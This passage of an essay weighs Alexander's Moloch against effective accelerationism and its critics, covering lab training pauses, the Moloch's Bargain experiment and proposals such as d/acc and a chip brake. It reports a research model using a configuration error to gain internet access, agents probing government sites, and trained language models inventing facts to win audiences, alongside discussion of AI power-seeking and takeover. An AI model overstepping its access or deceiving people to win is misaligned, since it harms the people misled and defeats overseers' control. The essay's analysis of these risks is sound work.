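The theorem in this form also assumes that each type's fitness stays the same as the population changes. Suppose instead that greedy rats always have 0.2 more fitness than careful ones, but that greed uses up the nuts and lowers every rat's fitness, by 0.4 once all of them are greedy. If all the rats start out careful, with a fitness of 1.0, greed still spreads, and selection lowers the average fitness to 0.8.

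Selection also uses up the variance it depends on. After ten generations on the first island, both the variance and the gain per generation have fallen to about half their original values. Improvement stops when the last artist dies. New variation has to come from mutation, or in an economy from invention, and Verdon and bayeslord are right that a regulator can stifle it. A dominant company can also stifle it by buying its rivals. Verdon and bayeslord would like many online communities with their own laws to compete for members and capital, but they expect even these to converge on "several viable models". Preserving variance would sometimes require protecting the losers, for instance by funding research that no company finds profitable.

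### What planners can't know

E/acc's better argument, which doesn't depend on physics or Fisher, is that an economy is too complicated for anyone to control from the top. Planners use simple models of what a rule will do. Information reaches them late and loses accuracy at each level of the hierarchy, and a corrupt person at the top can damage the whole system. Verdon and bayeslord add that total surveillance wouldn't solve this, because planners would still have to reduce what they saw to models people can understand. A free market lets many people try different things, so one person's mistake doesn't spread to everyone.

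Much of this is an old case for markets, best known from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and the record of central planning in the twentieth century supports it. The same case counts against Alexander's Gardener, a planner that nobody could correct. Alexander could reply that a superintelligence would know far more than any ministry. But the society it governed might be full of other clever machines, and so be that much harder to predict.

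The argument weakens when a mistake can't be undone. Trial and error works because people survive the errors and learn from them. If each of a hundred new technologies carried an independent 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would be about 37 per cent, and the survivors would have learned very little about the risk. Preventing one particular harm, such as the sale of smallpox, also takes less knowledge than running an economy and setting its prices.

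Verdon answered on the podcast Manifold in July 2026 that nobody can estimate the benefits we would lose by stopping AI. That is probably true, but benefits that uncertain can't clearly outweigh the risks. He also said that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely, and compared them to researchers who study dangerous viruses and let one escape. The warning is reasonable for some kinds of research, but it is a poor reason to stop thinking about accidents in general, since engineers have made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes.

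The movement's founders support some safety work. One of them, bayeslord, has said that efforts to make AI reliable are valuable, and The New Atlantis reports that both founders say they support aligning AI with human welfare. They object to letting fear or a central authority direct technology. Their position doesn't address the case Alexander cares about most, in which every company would like to be more careful but none can risk going first.

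### Why follow the universe?

Even if the physics did show that nature favours ever more powerful civilisations, it would not follow that people ought to help. Philosophers call this the is-ought problem, because facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what should happen. A reader of the "Notes" replied with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The LessWrong essay adds that nature favoured infant death just as much, and that if people can choose whether to go along with this tendency, it can't be very strong, since nobody can choose whether to obey a law like gravity.

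Effective accelerationists reply that resistance loses anyway. Verdon and bayeslord write that an adaptive system will outperform a static one in the long run, and Verdon said on Manifold, "You don't actually have the power to stop progress". This reply has the same weakness as Land's appeal to victory, because a rat that gives up art to survive has still lost the art.

The reply also makes the movement's purpose unclear, since nobody needs to campaign for the inevitable. Verdon answers that people can still avoid self-defeating mistakes and unnecessary suffering on the way. That makes sense, but it partly relies on suffering as a standard, which he had rejected earlier in the same conversation. He had said that suffering isn't objective from the standpoint of physics, and proposed measuring civilisation by the free energy it captures.

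He went on to describe his aim as keeping civilisation going for as long as possible. This is better than maximising entropy, and it escapes the objection about black holes. But it also weakens the case for e/acc, because someone with this aim should be especially afraid of anything that might end civilisation, and should give up a good deal of speed to avoid it. A stable tyranny might also do well by this standard.

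### Would unconscious minds lose?

Alexander feared that minds under enough pressure might give up consciousness to compete. Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about such "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. They base this on the assumption, which they don't argue for, that intelligence turns into consciousness at sufficient scale.

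Competition would preserve consciousness if consciousness did some job more efficiently than anything else could, and would otherwise remove it. Human experience offers support for both outcomes. People seem to need conscious attention to learn to drive, but an experienced driver can cover a familiar road while thinking about dinner. Evidence from one family of animals may be a poor guide to minds built in another way.

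Markets also have trouble selecting for consciousness, because a company that buys an AI system can measure its performance and cost but not whether it feels anything. Buyers can therefore favour conscious machines only if consciousness shows up in performance. Verdon said in 2026 that whether machines are conscious was only then becoming a serious debate, though companies had already been paying for the machines' work for years. Nobody has shown that unconscious machines would outcompete conscious ones, but e/acc has given no good reason to expect otherwise.

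This matters a lot by e/acc's own standards. The "Notes" describe carrying "the light of consciousness/intelligence" to the stars, as if the two always occurred together. A reader's comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another LessWrong post, reports that Verdon doesn't expect murderous AI because a world with less consciousness would have less value. If he did say this, he was predicting what will happen from what would be good, but competition doesn't reliably produce good outcomes.

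### Land's heirs, with more hope

E/acc is closer to Land on human survival than its cheerful tone suggests. The "Notes" profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. Verdon said on Manifold that humans who stay as they are will gradually become less fit and die out. But unlike Land, he also offers humans a partnership with machines. He hopes for a symbiosis in which people merge with machines or use AI to improve their own genes, and he expects each of these paths to happen somewhere. He wants humans and machines to adapt to each other's interests, and worries that a human movement to unplug the machines could provoke the war its members fear.

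Land and Verdon differ more on politics. Land abhors democracy, while Verdon says he wants everybody to control their own fate and mainly opposes concentrated power, whether in a company or a government. Verdon says less about voting than about open-source software, which he considers an imperfect but useful way to spread AI. E/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll that The New Atlantis cites. But their plan for competing online communities resembles Land's idea of exit.

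Verdon still argues for e/acc in public. In April 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from a16z crypto, presents the episode as e/acc against a more careful form of acceleration. On Manifold that July, he said every AI lab was a "doomer lab" when he arrived in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he set out to provide a counterweight. He now wants a synthesis and says he would like his opponents to challenge him.

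The wider political camp that favours acceleration has struggled more. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht says its main demand is that government leave AI alone, citing attempts to bar American states from passing AI laws while offering no federal law in their place. He thinks this strategy is becoming visibly untenable, and that people who favour technology should ask their representatives for something better.

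Verdon has come to focus more on who holds the technology. He said on Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, because whoever is ahead could predict and dominate everyone else. Alexander's Gardener requires such a gap. Verdon would spread the power as evenly as possible and rely on capitalism to turn self-interest into "emergent altruism". Markets often do this, but only while businesses need workers and customers, as in Alexander's coffee plantation example. Spreading AI widely would prevent one kind of tyranny, but it would not by itself ensure that the competing systems or their owners keep needing everyone else.

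## How have writers who fear Moloch replied?

Only Vitalik Buterin set out mainly to answer effective accelerationism. The other writers either wrote before it existed or were mainly answering something else. Two replies, from 2015 and 2019, defend ordinary life against Alexander's pessimism. They also weaken Land's case, because he and Alexander both think competition strips away whatever doesn't help people compete. Later writers asked whether the winner of such a competition would be worth having, and whether Alexander's Gardener would be any safer.

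### Why traps often fail

Alexander's country of electric shocks looks stable only because its citizens never talk in private. In 2015, an early critic imagined a family dinner where someone says the rules are absurd. The rules require the others to kill him, but they love him and agree with him, so nobody does. They stop shocking themselves at home and tell friends they trust, and the rule loses its force one household at a time. Paid informers would make this much harder, so some traps of this kind could still last, but only if somebody maintained them.

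The same critic addressed Alexander's example of a thousand fish farms around one lake. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700, but an owner who then unplugs his filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. Others copy him, and the lake is soon polluted again.

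The critic's remedy is a contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed. An owner who refuses can no longer hope for $999, because his refusal cancels the deal and leaves him with nothing. So he signs, and a court fines him if he cheats later. The weakness is that the last owner to sign could demand $100 a month from each of the other 999, who would still be better off paying. The remedy also relies on coordination, Alexander's fourth brake, because it needs a court, though a court is far smaller than a Gardener.

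In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz went through Alexander's fourteen examples and found that nearly all of them turn out better in practice than in theory. For example, poison does not keep turning up in coffee, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. He thinks people who despair are treating every contest as perfect competition, an idealised market where many sellers offer identical goods to fully informed buyers and anyone can enter freely, so the price falls to the cost of production.

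Suppose every grower can produce a bag of coffee for $1.00, and one of them spends another 5 cents a bag on shade and rest breaks for the workers. Under perfect competition the price falls to $1.00 and he goes out of business. But if the price stays at $1.20, perhaps because buyers are loyal, he makes 15 cents a bag instead of 20 and stays in business.

Alexander could answer that small differences compound. If two such growers start out equal and reinvest everything, the harsher one's output grows by 20 per cent a season and the kinder one's by about 14 per cent. After twenty seasons the harsher one is more than two and a half times as large as the other. Imperfect competition therefore gives the kinder grower more time, and much more if owners spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, or if customers will pay extra for decent treatment.

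Zvi also suspects that people often sacrifice what they value so that others will notice, rather than to become more efficient. He admits that he hasn't yet justified this. An example would be an employee who answers emails at midnight to look devoted. To the extent that he is right, some sacrifices that look inevitable are closer to fashion, and people could stop making them without losing much.

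However, he concedes that none of this would protect anyone from a superintelligent AI. The 2015 critic also left superintelligence and self-copying digital minds as unsolved problems. So neither reply refutes Alexander's fears about AI, though he can't use everyday life as strong evidence for them. The replies weaken Land's argument more, because he thinks modern economies already show means replacing every other end.

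### A pause in training

AI companies make a good test because they are racing and some of their leaders say they would like to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, days after its rival Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On 25 September, OpenAI announced another pause, covering the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces this pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the containment and monitoring the company now uses.

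OpenAI evidently had some room to stop, unlike a starving rat. Competition may even have encouraged it to pause. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause. Companies compete for staff as well as customers, so caution can be a competitive advantage when staff care about safety.

But the pause ended within weeks, and one company stopping is not coordination. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that Anthropic had held back too, suspending non-essential training and moving about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work. Each company acted separately, in response to its own accidents.

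Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival labs. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. President Trump replied that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it leads China by a lot. But a long lead would allow the United States to pause and still be ahead.

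*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a more recent proposal for shared rules. At each agreed threshold of capability, a lab would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared because of the trap, in which a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The proposal resembles the fish farmers' contract, but it leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a lab would pass it. Also, no court has power over both American and Chinese labs. OpenAI promises to support international rules on when development should slow or stop, which may be the nearest substitute.

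### How much does goodness cost?

In January 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began publishing a series of essays called *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He writes mainly about people who fear AI, but also discusses Land and e/acc. He points out that Alexander's conclusion depends on facts that nobody has established, such as how uncompetitive different sorts of goodness are, even at the limit of technology, and how well minds more intelligent than ours would coordinate. Yudkowsky, who fears AI at least as much as Alexander does, generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid multipolar traps.

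Carlsmith refers to a debate about the "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly the idea that people with good aims can copy a ruthless rival's methods and, like the paperclip machine, postpone their goal until they have won. That could work for someone who wants a galaxy full of art, but someone who wants never to deceive anyone can't postpone honesty until the contest is over. So if competition destroys anything good, it should destroy good conduct first.

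### Training models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of pressure on two small open language models, a Qwen and a Llama with 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then played an audience of 20 characters who commented on both messages and chose one.

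One training method taught the model to imitate the messages most of the audience preferred. A second also taught it to predict the audience's comments, and on average this did slightly better. El and Zou then ran each trained model against its untrained version on new items, where equal models would each win half the time. GPT-4o checked the messages for deception. The results for the second method were:

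| Setting | Model | Wins above 50 per cent (percentage points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

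Deception rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as a harm, rose in both models' campaign statements.

Some of the increases are less dramatic than they sound. Qwen's false posts rose by 189 per cent, but that is about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rise in misleading sales pitches was smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent.

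Llama's gain in sales and Qwen's gain on social media appear to have come mostly from messages that the checker considered honest, so a company that filtered out the others would have kept most of its advantage. After training, 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches were deceptive. Even if the whole audience had preferred every one of them, they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives at most 2.4 of 7.5 points. The checker may have missed subtler exaggeration, which would weaken this conclusion. For Qwen's campaign statements, deception could in principle account for the whole gain.

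An obvious limitation of the simulated audiences is that they can't find out that a message is false. El and Zou did test Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), very close to the simulated result. But those people weren't buying anything. A real customer who receives a plastic case instead of a silicone one can return it and leave a bad review.

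The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the characters' biographies with bare facts such as age and income, the trained models still won more often. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not increase on average.

The experiment covers only the first half of Alexander's rule, in which a competitor finds a value to sacrifice. It doesn't show rivals copying the deception until the advantage disappears, and it doesn't test how far reputation or law would restrain them. At least one safeguard already existed, because OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to use it to train one of the company's models. They found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

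### Would the winner deserve to win?

Carlsmith asks whether people who side with strength wherever it leads would still side with it if it put people in prison camps, or if it were a swarm of self-copying machines that ate their mothers. He thinks very few accelerationists would say yes, and allows that Land may be better read as a nihilist than as a worshipper of power.

Carlsmith finds that casual admirers of Land often blur the forecast that strength will lead to good things with the claim that strength is good whatever it leads to. Asked what they would think if the Nazis were strong, they tend to reply that the Nazis wouldn't be, which defends only the forecast. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the forecast because he thinks strength favours goodness in various ways, but anyone who relies on it should be willing to change sides if the evidence turns against it. Much of e/acc's optimism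 is a forecast of this kind, so its supporters ought to care a great deal about results like El and Zou's.

In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith considers an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present the "dream time". Hanson accuses people who fear AI of treating it as a hostile out-group. He expects AIs to resemble us because they will have to fit into human jobs and obey laws. He adds that human values will change beyond recognition even without AI, more through competition and accident than through reflection.

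Carlsmith thinks the first part is under-argued, because a machine can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and laws may not protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes the second part more seriously but draws a different conclusion. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after we fully understood them, that looks like a reason to steer the future more rather than relax about machines.

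Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us share their values. But an AI built to make paperclips would also be glad to have its own values, so Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. This test would allow a good deal of moral change, but it doesn't support change that happens only because some values outcompete others.

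### The danger in the Gardener

Carlsmith is almost as uneasy about Alexander's remedy. Alexander admitted that perfect coordination risks a Stalin, but Carlsmith thinks Alexander has largely accepted that risk by the end of the essay. Yudkowsky often seems to accept it too. He has said that somebody may need to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he gave destroying all the world's advanced chips as an example of roughly how much power this would take. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

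Carlsmith also points out that people who fear AI condemn it for wanting to rule the universe, while some of them want humans, or something with human values, to rule it. They can reply that the difference in values is what matters. Carlsmith answers that societies have good reasons to distrust people who seek total power for good ends, and that they developed individual rights and checks and balances partly in response to such people. He does support some control. He thinks it should be illegal to build bioweapons in a basement, and that if the same reasoning applies to AI, people should follow it.

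A mind that is easily satisfied, or that cares only about the next ten years, has much less to gain from conquest. Carlsmith thinks the idea that AIs will all converge on dangerous kinds of power-seeking is one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, though he still finds the risk disturbingly high.

Some people who fear Moloch accept Land's forecast that the race ends in an intelligence that wants only more power, and disagree with him only in wanting to prevent it. They add that even a single ruler wouldn't be safe, because a mind has parts, and the parts that seek influence over the others will tend to get it. A Gardener would therefore have to check itself constantly for changes in its values, perhaps by restoring earlier copies of itself.

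Cells in the human body can also compete, and Alexander counts cancer among his traps, but Zvi remarks that most people die of something else. Bodies suppress this competition for decades. A Gardener would have to suppress its own internal competition for billions of years, but unlike a body, it could compare itself with a stored original.

Buterin hopes to avoid both the race and the single ruler. In 2023 he proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, as an alternative to e/acc. He shares Verdon's enthusiasm for technology and his fear of concentrated power, but he would give priority to technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that is very hard to hack.

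Alexander argued against walled gardens on the grounds that a peaceful society must spend more and more to keep outsiders out. Buterin is betting that technology can make this defense cheaper. The bet looks reasonable for germs and hackers but worse for economic competition, because tools such as air filters don't help a worker whose job a machine can do for less.

In 2025 Buterin also proposed an emergency brake, for use if making companies liable for harm proved too weak. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. Those bodies could withhold it to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could switch off a rival and carry on alone. This would let competitors stop together without giving anyone a Gardener's power to decide what happens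 next, but governments and chip-makers would first have to agree to build it.
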